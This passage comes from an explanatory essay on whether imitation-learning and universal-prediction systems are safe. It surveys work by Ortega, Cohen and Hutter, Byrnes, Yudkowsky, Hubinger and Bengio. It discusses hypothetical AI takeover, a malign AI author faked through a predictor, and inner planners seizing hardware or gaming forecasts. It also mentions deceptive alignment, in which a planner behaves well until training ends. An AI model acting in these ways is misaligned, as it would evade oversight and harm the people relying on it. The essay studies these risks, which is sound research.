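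The predictor now has to choose a box itself. It picks box 1 at random, then applies Bayes' rule as if the expert had made that choice. Since the expert opens box 1 only when the prize is inside, the rule gives a probability of 1 that the prize is there, but the real probability is still one half.

Ortega and colleagues recommend that the predictor treat its own actions as interventions. The two ways of updating differ by one factor:

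- Conditioning multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by the probability it gave to the action and by the probability it gave to the observation that followed.
- Intervening multiplies the weight only by the probability the hypothesis gave to the observation, given the action.

In both cases, the weights are then rescaled to add up to 1. An intervening predictor that picks box 1 still assigns a probability of one half to the prize being there, and learns whether it is when the box opens.

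The imitator that Cohen and colleagues define conditions on its own actions. In the yes-or-no example, the machine takes over on the eleventh day with weights of 0.80 on the steady hypothesis and 0.20 on the switching one. Suppose it answers "no", and nothing it observes afterwards helps distinguish the two hypotheses. The machine counts this random error as evidence that the person has changed, so the weight of the switching hypothesis rises to 0.69 and the chance of another "no" on the twelfth day rises to 0.65.

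A conditioning imitator eventually settles on one hypothesis, and its chance of settling on any particular one equals that hypothesis's weight when the imitator takes over. It behaves as if it had drawn one model of the person at random on the first day and followed it from then on. An intervening imitator in the same position keeps the weights at 0.80 and 0.20, so its behaviour is in effect based on a new draw of the model every day.

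This difference affects whether an imitator's departures from the person could add up to a goal. Suppose a rival hypothesis has a weight of 0.20, and a scheme to divert money needs ten consecutive actions that only the rival predicts. A conditioning imitator completes the scheme with probability 0.20. An intervening imitator has to draw the rival ten times in a row, which has a probability of about one in ten million if its observations do not favour either hypothesis. But drawing a hypothesis again for each action also damages ordinary imitation. Suppose one hypothesis says that a person always writes in English and another says always in French. An intervening imitator may change languages in the middle of a letter, because it does not treat the sentences it has already written as evidence of which language the person uses.

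Observations can correct a self-confirmed mistake only if they are informative enough. Ortega and colleagues consider five slot machines, of which the best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. Their expert chooses the best one with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. When a conditioning imitator plays the third machine, conditioning on that choice multiplies the odds that this machine, rather than any particular other, is the best by six. If the machine then fails to pay out, this divides the odds by only three, so a losing play still doubles them. In sample runs of twenty rounds, two of three conditioning imitators settled on a wrong machine, while all three intervening imitators came to favour the best one.

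The problem disappears if the person has no hidden information, and it is small if the observations soon reveal what the person knew. Otherwise, no number of recorded demonstrations is enough to train an imitator that intervenes correctly. If the expert opened box 1 in a recorded round and the imitator, replaying that round, opens box 2, the rest of the recording no longer applies. A different recording that begins with box 2 doesn't help either, because the prize was probably somewhere else in that round. Ortega and colleagues solve this by letting the imitator act during training while an expert who knows the hidden facts reveals, at each step, what they would have done.

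### A universal imitator that takes turns

Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, builds this rule into a universal predictor. Each hypothesis is a program that generates a complete interaction, including the agent's actions and the world's responses, and shorter programs have more prior weight. "The world" means everything outside the agent, so it includes any demonstrator. After t turns,

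w(h | history) is proportional to w(h) × h(o₁ | a₁) × h(o₂ | a₁ o₁ a₂) × … × h(oₜ | everything before it).

The product includes only the probabilities of the world's responses. To act, the agent uses these weights to average the hypotheses' probabilities for its next action, then draws an action at random from the resulting distribution.

This rule prevents self-confirmation, but it leaves the agent with no way to learn how to act. If two programs predict the same responses from the world but different actions for the agent, the ratio of their weights never changes. Ortega therefore adds a turn-taking interface, which he calls a gate. At each action slot in the transcript, a random draw gives the turn to the agent with probability ρ and otherwise to the world. The agent cannot tell in advance whether it or the world will get the turn, so it has to use the same forecast in both cases.

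The plain-language version of the paper compares this to learning to cook. As Ortega describes it, the chef sometimes demonstrates the next step and sometimes waits for the learner to do it, and the learner cannot predict which will happen. The chef's steps are observations, so they count as evidence. On the learner's own turns, the learner's step is compared with the counterfactual action, which is the step the chef would have taken at that point.

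If μ is the program that truly generates the world, and it is among the hypotheses, the theorem states that

sum over the agent's turns of the expected KL divergence between the counterfactual action and the agent's action ≤ r · ln[1/w(μ)],

where r is an upper limit on ρ/(1 − ρ), the odds that the agent gets the turn. The proof has two steps. The actions that the world writes are part of what the agent observes, so the argument from dominance limits the agent's total expected error on those slots to ln[1/w(μ)]. The random draw then extends the limit to the agent's own turns. The size of the error at each slot is fixed before the draw, so on average the agent's turns contribute ρ/(1 − ρ) times as much error as the world's turns do.

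If the agent and the world are equally likely to get each turn, the limit for a world with a 1,000-bit program is 693 nats. The agent's probability for some outcome is then off by more than 50 percentage points on at most 1,386 turns on average. If the world's choices involve no chance, the agent makes at most 693 wrong choices on average, however long the interaction lasts. If the agent takes 99% of the turns, all these limits are 99 times as high.

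The theorem makes progress on compounding error because it compares the agent with the demonstrator in the histories that actually occur, including those that the agent's own mistakes have produced. But it requires the demonstrator to keep taking a share of the turns for ever. As that share approaches zero, r grows without limit, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a machine that replaces a person completely. The program μ must also describe both the demonstrator and the demonstrator's surroundings, which could make it enormous.

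Ortega describes two ways in which demonstrations can fail to carry over to the learner's own turns. The first is selection bias, as when the chef demonstrates the easy steps and leaves the hard ones to the learner. The second is that something in the history can reveal whose turn it is. If the learner can tell the turns apart, a hypothesis can match the chef on the chef's turns but predict different behaviour on the learner's. This hypothesis predicts every demonstration perfectly, so no demonstration can refute it, and its influence on the learner's turns depends on its prior weight. For example, an accountant who goes on holiday and leaves a machine in charge gives the machine a clear cue that it is now the one acting.

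Ortega states that these results do not guarantee safety, because they limit how far the agent departs from the counterfactual action but do not cover what happens when it carries that action out. Like the original convergence theorem, they also do not establish when the errors occur.

### When the predictor is part of what it predicts

Both the convergence theorem and Ortega's version of it require the truth to be among the hypotheses. A person who always contradicts the forecasts breaks this condition, but a person who doesn't want to mislead the machine may break it too. For example, the accountant may ask how the machine would handle an invoice before deciding whether to leave it in the tray. A full description of the accountant's behaviour then has to include the predictor, which is uncomputable, so that description may not be among the hypotheses.

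Game theorists call the missing condition a grain of truth, meaning that the predictor gives the truth positive weight from the start. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains why this condition is hard to satisfy when two learners predict each other. If the first learner's policy is missing from the second learner's list of possible policies, adding it changes the second learner's forecasts and therefore its best policy. That new policy may be missing from the first learner's list, and adding it there changes the first learner in turn. To satisfy the condition, the list must be rich enough to include the policies of the learners that use it.

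Fallenstein and colleagues found a way to construct such a list in 2015, using an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. The oracle answers questions about whether a given program's probability of outputting 1 is greater than some number, and the program may itself consult the oracle. This seems to lead to a paradox. Suppose a program asks whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 0, and if the oracle always answers no, the program always outputs 1, so the answer is false either way.

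The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random when the true probability equals p. If it answers this program's question with a fair coin toss, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the answers are consistent. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that some oracle is consistent in this way for all programs at once.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) uses the oracle to define a class of environments that contains the Bayesian agents who reason about that class. A grain of truth does not guarantee that such agents act well, and the paper gives an example of a Bayesian agent that plays badly in an unknown environment. Agents do better with Thompson sampling, which means drawing one hypothesis at random according to its weight and acting on it. They converge to a situation in which none could gain more than a small amount by changing its strategy.

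The oracle is not computable, but *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) shows that similar results need only limit-computable strategies. A computer can approximate these with a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, although there may be no way to tell when it has settled.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (November 2025) offers an alternative called a reflective universal inductor, a simplicity-weighted mixture of programs that can query the mixture's own forecasts. The paper proves that such a predictor exists and that, with probability one, its forecasts of the whole future converge to the truth in every world those programs can generate. These include worlds with agents that use the same predictor. The inductor is closer than a reflective oracle to Solomonoff's original design, because programs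 that run for ever without an output add nothing to its forecasts. However, all the agents must share one prior and can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead.

It is unclear whether a given prior allows only one such inductor. This matters when forecasts influence the person being predicted. If someone always does whatever the machine predicts, a forecast of either "yes" or "no" would prove correct once made. A predictor may therefore be consistent even if the person's character does not determine what it predicts.

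The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* treat their own actions as evidence, which Ortega's rule forbids. The paper defends this with the case of two identical programs that must each decide whether to cooperate. An agent that counts its own choice as evidence expects its copy to choose the same way, so it has a reason to cooperate. This is reasonable because the agent's hypotheses describe the agent itself, and its choice carries information about programs like it. In the example of the prize and the frog, by contrast, every hypothesis is that the expert chose the box, even when the machine chose it.

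A predictor with a grain of truth could also consider the hypothesis that the expert acted up to a certain step and the machine has acted since. Under that hypothesis, the machine's choice of a box is not evidence about the prize. But the sequence now contains the machine's actions, so convergence means predicting the machine accurately, rather than the person. The predictions could become perfect even if the machine had drifted far from the person it was built to imitate.

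## If the imitation is accurate, is it as safe as the person imitated?

Suppose the builders of an imitator have solved these problems, so that in every situation the machine faces, its actions have almost the same probabilities as the person's would. Its safety then depends on what the person would do in its place. Cohen and Hutter argue that imitation this accurate is enough to make human extinction very unlikely. Their argument is persuasive for a machine in roughly the circumstances people live in, but weaker for one with more power, time or copies than any person has had.

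### The argument from human history

Cohen and Hutter base their argument on the claims that no person has ever gained total control over humanity and that very few people would accept human extinction if they did. They contrast imitators with long-term planning agents, which developers train to be as competent as possible, and want regulators to treat imitators less strictly.

The idea of comparing whole futures makes the argument more precise. Let D be the imitator's remaining error in nats, added up over the whole future, and let q be the chance that the imitator ever brings about a certain catastrophe. If the person would never bring it about in the same surroundings, then

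q ≤ 1 − e^(−D),

which is close to D when D is small. The person's future never contains the catastrophe, so a predictor that gives it probability q loses at least −ln(1 − q) nats on that future. With 0.02 nats of error left, the chance of catastrophe is at most about 2%. To get the chance below one in a million, the error has to fall to about a millionth of a nat.

An accurate imitation is therefore also unlikely to cause disasters that the person would never cause. But the bound depends on what the person would do in the machine's surroundings, and the historical data only covers people acting in their own surroundings.

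### Power that nobody has had

When Cohen and Hutter's paper appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader accepted its conclusion but objected to this step. The reader argued that nobody has taken total control of humanity because nobody has been able to, so history contains no evidence about what people would do if they could. The reader would be surprised if fewer than a tenth of people were willing to take ten trillion dollars without others' consent if they could keep and spend it.

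Another reader defended the paper, arguing that most people who came into a fortune would invest it and look after their families instead of taking risks to multiply it. People also tend to gain power slowly, so a good imitator would avoid a sudden rise, and there would probably be many imitators to hold any one of them back. This reader thought hardly anyone would want extinction, since it would kill their friends and family and leave nobody to admire them. The first reader was also fairly confident that most people would not want extinction, but considered this an extrapolation. That reader thought imitators are probably safe because they will not be very powerful, and that their human motives are a much less certain protection.

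The objection weakens Cohen and Hutter's claim about total control more than their claim about extinction. Even a tyrant usually wants subjects, so the claim that few people would accept extinction seems sound without any data on absolute power. However, an accurate imitation of an ambitious person might still set up a lasting dictatorship, which their conclusion does not cover. The claim about total control holds for an imitator with ordinary human abilities, because it would be no more able to take over the world than the person is, but the claim is doubtful for a machine with human motives and greater abilities.

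The researcher Wei Dai has raised the broader concern that people themselves may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances. An imitation might receive evidence that it is a machine or that its childhood memories are invented, or it might have to manage thousands of other imitations. A real person in these situations might panic or develop new ambitions, and an accurate imitation would do the same.

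Michael Cohen replied that these worries are minor compared with the usual ones about advanced AI. He argued that if the demonstrators are well-adjusted people, strange experiences are unlikely to end with everyone dead. The operators can also choose what the machine observes. If the messages it receives look like those the real people received, nothing in its history indicates that anything unusual has happened. This precaution is useful for routine work, such as paying invoices, but harder to maintain when the work has no precedent.

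Dai also worried about the operators. Cohen had suggested that several billion imitators, roughly one for each living person, could monitor the world and prevent anyone from building dangerous AI. The operators could control the imitators' behaviour with rewards and punishments, which would require almost no resources because the operators would control everything the imitators observed. Dai answered that running such a system could corrupt the values of the people in charge. Many rulers have held great power over others, so history does provide evidence on this point, and much of it is discouraging.

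### Many fast copies

A program can be copied many times and run at high speed. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes raised this possibility with Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student of Hutter's, in a debate that ran through 2025 and 2026. Byrnes asked why, if a machine could imitate a person faithfully, we wouldn't run a million copies at a hundred times human speed and have them work on AI safety. They would do 100 million years of work in each calendar year.

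Wyeth replied that it may be hard to imitate a person faithfully for a thousand years. Nobody has lived that long, so it is unclear what a correct imitation would do. At a hundred times human speed, a copy would reach that age in ten years.

Running many copies also turns small risks into near certainties. Suppose a person has one chance in a million per year of doing something disastrous. Over a combined 100 million years of work, the copies would do it about a hundred times if their choices were independent.

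Safety also depends on who is imitated. If the machine imitates a group, each copy may in effect pick one member at random and act like that member from then on. If one member in a thousand would try to seize power when given the chance, about a thousand of a million copies would try. The other 999,000 might stop them, much as most societies contain their criminals. If every copy imitates the same person, the copies behave more alike, so either almost none would try or almost all would, and in the second case few would be left to stop them.

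### Text that somebody else may have written

So far, the machine has been predicting the actions of one specified person. A machine that predicts text in general must infer from the context who is writing, and the most likely author may not be the person its users have in mind.

Gwern Branwen explored one version of this problem in a 2022 short story, *It Looks Like You're Trying to Take Over the World*. In Cohen and Hutter's restatement, an imitator trained on human text comes to treat its own recent output as the opening of a story about the birth of a superintelligent AI. It predicts that the AI in the story will take control of the world and wipe out humanity, and because it carries out its predictions as actions, it does the same. Branwen thought the scenario plausible enough to discuss, but not likely.

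Cohen and Hutter reply that the imitator learned from a record of what people did in various situations. The hypothesis that people on Earth are producing the text is true, and they argue that it is a better explanation than a story. In their view, the imitator would favour the story hypothesis only if someone deliberately began such a story. They mention ChaosGPT, a 2023 AI agent whose user instructed it to destroy humanity.

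Their second reply is that even then, the predicted author is human. A person could write a story about an AI that conquers the world and connect the character's actions to the internet. This would not endanger the world, because human authors do not know how to conquer it. They can outline a strategy and write that it succeeds, but what they write would not work as a plan.

This second reply is convincing about a total takeover but less reassuring about smaller harms, since a competent novelist could write a fraudulent email that would deceive a real reader. If someone acted on the machine's text, it could do as much damage as a human author's text could.

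*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) considers a case that neither reply covers, in which the most likely author of the text being predicted is a real and capable AI. Such an AI could write a plan that works. If it would also slip something harmful into its answer, an accurate prediction of that answer would include the harmful part.

A predictor using Bayes' rule could correctly conclude that an AI is the author of a text. Suppose one document in 10,000 comes from a highly capable AI and the rest come from people. An ordinary letter that either is equally likely to write leaves that proportion unchanged. But suppose the text begins with a mathematical proof that appears in one AI document in ten and only one human document in a million. The odds are now about ten to one that an AI is the author, so the predictor gives this a probability of about 91% and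 continues the text accordingly.

The danger grows with the difficulty of the request. Hubinger and colleagues explain that to get more out of a predictor, its users have to condition on something less likely, meaning that they have to ask what would follow if some improbable thing had happened. For example, they might ask for the text of a future paper that solves a problem nobody can solve today. In a simple model of this, the predictor gives a probability m to the existence of a malign AI that can fake whatever the users ask for. If no such AI exists, real success has a probability s. Once the context states that success has occurred,

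chance that the malign AI is behind it = m / (m + (1 − m)s).

If m is 1%, a request for something with an even chance of happening carries a risk of about 2%. The risk rises to about 50% if the chance of real success is 1%, and to about 91% if the chance is 0.1%.

Conditioning may still be worthwhile. In the middle case, the predictor describes a real success about half the time, whereas people who simply waited for one would have about a 1% chance. Hubinger and colleagues say that this large advantage depends on the probability of a malign AI being well below 50%. The simple model gives a similar result, since when m reaches 50%, the chance that the predictor describes a real success falls to about s, which is no better than waiting.

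Users can lower the risk by describing a setting in which capable AI is unlikely, such as a letter written in 1990. This works well when people of that time could have fulfilled the request. If the request is far beyond them, the predictor again has to weigh a very improbable person against some other explanation.

An imitator of one particular person has better protection, because years of records identify the author. But Cohen and Hutter's first reply depended on people actually producing the text, and they stop doing so when the machine takes over. The accountant's correspondents may notice that every reply now arrives within a second, and some may ask whether they are writing to a computer. A predictor that allows for a change of author could correctly infer that an AI is writing and start to predict what AIs write. An imitator that treats its own actions as interventions would ignore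 the evidence in its own replies, but it would still learn from the correspondents' remarks.

### How capable can an imitator be?

The argument from history is strongest if the imitator has no more ability than the person. AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in the 2023 essay *GPTs are predictors, not imitators* that predicting people can take more ability than they have. One of his examples is a list in which each entry gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. The author of the list only has to choose two primes and multiply them. A reader who sees the product first has to factor it to predict the primes, which is far harder when the numbers are large. A universal predictor has unlimited computing power, so it could do this.

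Predictive ability of this kind usually doesn't show in the machine's actions. If a mediocre chess player finds the best move 30% of the time, an accurate imitator also plays it 30% of the time and makes the player's mistakes at the same rate, even if calculating those probabilities takes great skill. Whether the calculation could pursue goals of its own is a separate question.

The list of primes is an exception. If someone types a new product in the same format, an accurate predictor gives its factors, which the person who wrote the list could not have worked out from the product alone. That person knew the primes before writing the product, but the predictor has to recover them from the text. If the record instead showed a person trying to factor products supplied by someone else, an accurate imitator would fail as often as that person does.

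Sampling therefore keeps behaviour at the human level when the person acted on the same information as the machine, in the same order and at a similar pace. Finished texts often don't meet these conditions. A mathematician may spend a month on a proof and publish only the final version, but a predictor of published proofs has to produce each line without the earlier drafts. An ideal predictor could write proofs that a person might have published, but in minutes each, which is faster than any person could produce them.

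### Imitating someone who keeps learning

A person's abilities also grow, and Byrnes and Wyeth disagreed about whether an imitator's would grow in the same way. In 2025, Wyeth proposed building more capable AI in stages. A person would first learn to work safely with an AI adviser slightly more capable than they are. An imitator would then learn to act as the two did together, and would take the person's place in the next stage. The plan relied on Cohen and Hutter's claim that imitation is probably safe. Byrnes objected that imitation can capture what a person is like at one moment, but not the process of working out new ideas over weeks and months.

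Byrnes proposed a test using AlphaZero, a program that learns chess by playing against itself. Engineers would train it until it reached a rating of 2,500, about the level of a human grandmaster. A neural network would then learn from the full history of AlphaZero's improvement. The engineers would freeze the network's weights and see whether it continued the improvement to 3,500, far above any human, which Byrnes was sure it would not.

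Wyeth agreed that existing methods would fail, but he expected future imitation learners to succeed if they could use a chess simulator and play about as many games as AlphaZero does. He argued that people learn, so a good enough imitation of a person must learn too. He also doubted that other kinds of AI would become dangerous long before imitation learners gained this ability. Byrnes replied that AlphaZero doesn't need human games to copy, so powerful AI could arrive even if imitation learners never gained it.

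Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, illustrated the reasoning with a simpler program, which starts by playing the video game Breakout at random and improves over a million rounds of practice. It learns by changing its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, could train on a record of this progress. But once its own weights were frozen, it would have to reproduce millions of further changes to the program's weights using only its temporary internal activity. Byrnes argued that the only practical way to find out what a large learning process will do is to run it. In his view, language models can imitate a man called Joe as he is today, or as he would be after a month of studying an established branch of mathematics, but they cannot imitate how he changes during that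 month well enough to predict what he would do after years of building a new field.

Several commenters on the essay thought the limit came from transformers rather than from imitation itself. One pointed out that a transformer's fixed number of layers limits how many learning steps it can carry out in sequence in a single pass. Another suggested that a model could write down what it had learned and read its notes later. Byrnes answered that notes on an unfamiliar subject would be as hard for the model to understand as a textbook on it. Wyeth also thought the problem was practical, and saw no reason in principle why an imitator could not learn to run a learning algorithm, including one that changes its own weights.

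The practical dispute is still open, but Byrnes and Wyeth agree about the ideal case. Byrnes grants that Solomonoff induction with unlimited computing power could imitate the whole process of learning, because its hypotheses include every computable learning algorithm. The Breakout program would be one of them, and the imitator would keep improving as the program did.

This makes the argument from history weakest for the ideal predictor. If Byrnes is right about practical imitators, their inability to learn for long makes them safer but also less useful. Their builders would be tempted to add a different method of learning, such as training for reward, and Cohen and Hutter's argument would no longer apply to the system. A universal predictor would not need this addition, because it would imitate everything that changes as a person studies and gains experience, including their values. If it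 ran at a hundred times human speed, its behaviour after four years would be a forecast of how the same person would behave after four centuries of study, based on a record of a few decades.

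## Does predicting a person who has goals give the predictor goals?

Knowing that a good chess player is trying to win helps to predict the player's next move. Similarly, an accountant may plan to put off two payments until a large customer has paid, and a program that missed this plan would give the delay a low probability. People choose many of their actions by planning, so a program that predicts them well in new situations will usually have to compute plans too, either by modelling a brain or by some shortcut. Several AI safety researchers have argued that a planner inside the predictor could come to act on its own goals.

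### Where the planning happens

Suppose the machine that imitates the accountant has to predict which receipts a tax inspector will ask for. It may simulate how the inspector would plan the audit. The machine uses the resulting plan as information about the inspector and doesn't carry it out.

When the machine itself delays two payments, it is carrying out a plan, and it does so because the accountant would have. Paul Christiano describes a planner like this as downstream of the imitation. If the accountant stopped worrying about the overdraft, a faithful imitator would stop acting to avoid it. More computing power would make the machine a closer copy of the same accountant, whereas a cleverer accountant would get better at achieving their own ends.

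A planner can also be upstream of the imitation, meaning that it has an aim of its own, such as accurate forecasts or more money, and imitates the accountant because that serves the aim. It behaves exactly as a downstream planner would unless another action would serve its aim better. Christiano expects most real cases to be messier than either extreme.

Solomonoff's formula has no planner of its own, because no step in the calculation depends on the forecast's effects. A planner can enter only as part of a hypothesis, and its influence then depends on that hypothesis's weight. A machine with limited computing power cannot run every program, so it needs a procedure for choosing what to compute, and a planner could also arise in that procedure.

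### Is perfect planning simpler than human planning?

In an online exchange about *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, Krueger explained that the worry was superhuman planning, which is presumably simpler than the human kind. Cohen and Hutter restate the argument in four steps:

1. "Achieve X optimally" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would".
2. At some point, the simplest description of some recorded human actions will be that they achieve X optimally.
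3. In similar situations, the imitator will therefore pursue X optimally instead of as a person would.
4. The optimal way to achieve X usually involves taking control of humanity, so that all its resources can go towards X.

Cohen and Hutter reject the middle two steps. A predictor has to explain the person's whole record, including the times when the person got by without a clear plan. A program that models the accountant as a perfect strategist in disputes with suppliers and an ordinary human otherwise is longer because it has to specify the exception.

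Suppose the exception for disputes takes 15 bits, and the goal and the instruction to pursue it perfectly take another 25. If H is the plain account of the accountant and R is the account with the exception, then after a record x

w(R | x) / w(H | x) = 2 to the power of −40 × R(x) / H(x).

R makes the same predictions as H until a dispute arises, so until then its weight stays at about a trillionth of H's. Then the accountant sends a polite letter. If H assigned that letter a probability of 0.5 and R assigned it 0.001, R's weight relative to H's falls by a factor of 500.

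A trillionth understates the risk, because there is a rival like R for every possible goal. Together, the rivals that share the 15-bit exception can have up to about 1/33,000 of H's weight. If the fourth step is right that almost every goal is best served by first gaining control, they might all predict similar actions in the first dispute. One polite letter would reduce their combined weight to about one 16-millionth of H's, and a second would reduce it to about one 8-billionth. The danger is therefore greatest in situations that are easy to describe but absent from the record.

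The calculation changes if the optimal account is the shorter one. In Krueger's example, the imitator leaves out the limit on how far ahead the person plans. If stating the limit takes 8 bits, the unlimited planner starts with 256 times the weight of the limited one. Suppose the person makes a decision that had a probability of 0.5 under the limited planner and 0.001 under the unlimited one. That would put the limited planner ahead by about two to one, and a second such decision would put it ahead by nearly 1,000 to one. If no recorded decision depends on how far ahead the person looks, the odds stay at 256 to one for the unlimited planner, and the machine will almost certainly follow that incorrect model when it first has to decide whether to lock the company's money away for a century.

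A record of routine payments might leave that question open. A fuller record of someone's life would probably settle it, because a powerful planner with no time limit would make many everyday decisions differently from a person. Cohen and Hutter point out that even very careful human work, such as agonizing for hours over the wording of a paper, looks nothing like taking over the world to ensure success. In their view, the argument relies on two different ideas of competence. The data contain ordinary diligence, which isn't especially dangerous, but nothing that resembles the dangerous kind of competence, which is seizing every available resource.

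If every recorded action happened to be optimal, the data would fit both accounts equally well. Cohen and Hutter reply that people generally can't tell which actions are optimal, so it is unclear how anyone could assemble such a record. Simple games are an exception. An imitator that had seen only perfect games of noughts and crosses might also play perfectly on a larger board, where the person would make mistakes. But "make the best move on the board" is a much narrower aim than "do whatever makes winning most likely", which might include threatening the opponent. Pursuing the broader aim requires a model of the opponent's life outside the game, which a record of moves does not help the predictor build.

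The record is less effective at ruling out a planner of ordinary human ability whose goal is slightly wrong. The accountant's behaviour may fit both "keep the suppliers paid" and "keep the suppliers from complaining" until a supplier fails to notice an unpaid invoice. An imitator that followed the second rule would have a goal the accountant lacked, but would be no better than the accountant at pursuing it.

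In the same online exchange, another participant argued that human behaviour would immediately rule out world-conquering planners. Krueger thought this was a very good argument but perhaps not decisive, because he had in mind a learner closer to a neural network than to a Bayesian predictor. A network might discover planning in a sudden leap and only later learn the limits and habits of human planning, and it would be dangerous in the interval. Cohen and Hutter answer a similar worry by saying that an advanced learner will probably make any small change that improves its explanation. This is a reason to expect the interval to end, but the network could still do harm if someone used it before then. The ideal predictor doesn't learn in leaps, because it considers planning both with and without human limits from the start.

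### Does a predictor need goals to decide what to compute?

Yudkowsky's *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) argues, against a suggestion he often heard, that an oracle, a superintelligent machine that only answers questions, would need goals "in order to decide how to think". Good answers are a tiny fraction of all possible outputs, and finding them takes a powerful process that chooses which information to gather and which methods to try. People overlook this process because they don't notice it in themselves. Someone who glances at a watch and says "7:30" has no sense of pursuing a goal, but the answer depends on a well-designed watch and on skills that began developing in infancy.

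Cohen and Hutter apply the argument to imitators as follows:

1. Imitating a person means predicting what the person would do.
2. Very good prediction sometimes requires decisions about where to direct attention and what to think about.
3. Those decisions must serve a goal, which is to make an accurate prediction.
4. Most goals are best served by first gaining complete control over humanity, if possible.
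5. The part of the predictor that directs its attention will recognize this and act on it.

This planner would produce the imitation as a means to its own aim of accuracy. But the argument requires a predictor with limited computing power. The step about attention does not hold for Solomonoff induction, which runs every program and never has to choose between them. Its prior also has no penalty for slow programs, so a hypothesis gains nothing by managing its time well.

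The 2022 essay *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* develops the argument for such a machine. A consequentialist here is a system that chooses actions for their results and considers every route to its objective. The essay describes a predictor that makes thousands of decisions a second about which inputs to attend to and when to stop thinking. Training has shaped all these decisions to improve accuracy. If the predictor later becomes able to hack its computer and get more resources, the natural generalization is to use that ability to improve accuracy too. The essay presents this as a default assumption rather than a firm conclusion.

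The same essay warns that a system can also become more accurate by changing what it is predicting. A machine predicting the images from a camera could get a perfect score by taking control of the camera and sending a blank image for ever. One remedy is to have the machine predict what would have happened if it had made no prediction, and to limit its objective to the current question.

### What would the planner know about its own actions?

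Cohen and Hutter base their main reply on what a subagent that directs attention would believe about its own choices. To choose actions for their results, the subagent needs a model of those results, and Cohen and Hutter consider two. In Model N, the narrow one, its choices affect only the calculation it is part of, until that calculation finishes. In Model M, the wide one, its choices change the state of a physical computer on Earth, and through it they could affect the rest of the world. Only a subagent that used Model M would see any advantage in taking control of humanity.

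Both models fit the subagent's experience, because engineers build computers so that a calculation has no visible effect on its surroundings before it produces a result. Some calculations might cause the hardware to violate its specifications and affect the outside world, but this is very unlikely to happen by accident, and a subagent using the narrow model would have no reason to attempt it. The choice between the models therefore depends on which is simpler, and Cohen and Hutter argue that the narrow one is much simpler.

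One objection is that the wide model adds almost no complexity, because the predictor already needs a good model of Earth to predict people, and Earth contains the computer. Cohen and Hutter answer that a model of Earth includes only the choices the subagent actually makes. To compare options, the subagent must also know what would happen if it chose differently. The wide model therefore needs a further rule, not supplied by the laws of physics, that finds the right computer within the model of Earth and changes its state to match each option.

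This shows that the wide model needs extra bits, but not how many. Specifying one of a billion billion possible locations for the machine takes about 60 bits. However, a predictor of the accountant has already located the accountant, so specifying "the machine that answers this person's letters" might take only 10 or 20 more. The narrow model also needs a few bits to specify which variable the subagent controls and how accuracy depends on it. The narrow model is probably simpler, but the gap could be much smaller than Cohen and Hutter suggest.

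The size of the gap could determine what the subagent does. Suppose that seizing extra hardware would reduce the surprise of the next forecast by 2 bits if the wide model is true, but the attempt would add 0.01 bits by using up computing time. With a gap of 20 bits, the wide model has about a millionth of the weight, so the expected gain is only 0.000002 bits and the attempt isn't worthwhile. If the gap is 5 bits, the expected gain rises to 0.06 bits, which is enough to justify the attempt.

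The subagent also has very little time, because the forecast is due within moments. Cohen and Hutter note that seizing control makes most sense for long-term goals, and that an accurate prediction is a short-term goal. This protection is weaker if the subagent cares about its accuracy over a year of forecasts. It would then care what happens after each calculation, and an imitator's history contains plenty of evidence about this, because the machine sends its replies and receives answers. The subagent might learn that blunt replies lead to shorter letters, which are easier to predict, and it could use this knowledge without doing anything unusual to the hardware.

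A commenter on the 2022 essay argued that training would remove such a planner. If it made a worse forecast now to make later ones easier, training would weaken whatever caused the drop in accuracy. The essay's author replied that a sufficiently capable planner would behave well until training ended. This possibility, called deceptive alignment, depends on how neural networks learn.

### Predicting agents without being one

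Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, distinguish between honestly predicting what agents will do and making predictions in order to influence events. They propose a predictor that estimates the probability that statements are true. It would treat most human text as evidence that someone made a claim, rather than as behaviour to copy. It would learn from a fixed set of data, and nobody would reward or select it based on what happened after people used its predictions. They call this consequence-invariance. The predictor could still forecast the effects of its own answers, but its training would not favour any of them.

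Yudkowsky and Bengio and colleagues both treat hitting a very small target as a sign of optimization, but they draw different conclusions. Yudkowsky argued that good answers are so rare that any machine that finds them must be a powerful optimizer. Bengio and colleagues argue that predictors capable of sustaining a complicated harmful scheme are also very rare, and that training searches for accuracy without any signal that would lead it to them. Under their assumptions, they prove that at every stage of training

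the probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

The possible predictors are grouped by training error. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training has favoured some over others, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

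The theorem does not establish that either number is small. Bengio and colleagues argue that C is small because nothing in training directly selects for harm. But if planning makes a predictor more accurate, training will favour planners, and C could be large if planners are also more likely to be dangerous. The theorem therefore does not resolve Yudkowsky's concern, but it restates the concern in terms of numbers that researchers could try to measure.

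The result also covers only harms that require many coordinated errors or very large errors. If training reached the lowest possible error, the predictor would match the Bayesian posterior, and its safety would depend on the posterior's predictions.

### Can a simulated planner act for itself?

Yudkowsky made a more direct argument about imitators in a January 2023 tweet, which Cohen and Hutter cite. It concerns means-end reasoning, which is working out what actions would bring about a desired result. They restate it in two steps:

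1. An imitator that can simulate people's means-end reasoning must contain the ability to do such reasoning.
2. The part that does this reasoning will probably discover that gaining control over humans is the best way to achieve its ends, and so it will do that.

The first step is plausible for both ideal and limited predictors. Cohen and Hutter object to the second. They argue that people are fairly good but a bit lazy at working out how to achieve their goals, and that predicting this reasoning does not require a planner that would use every resource in the universe.

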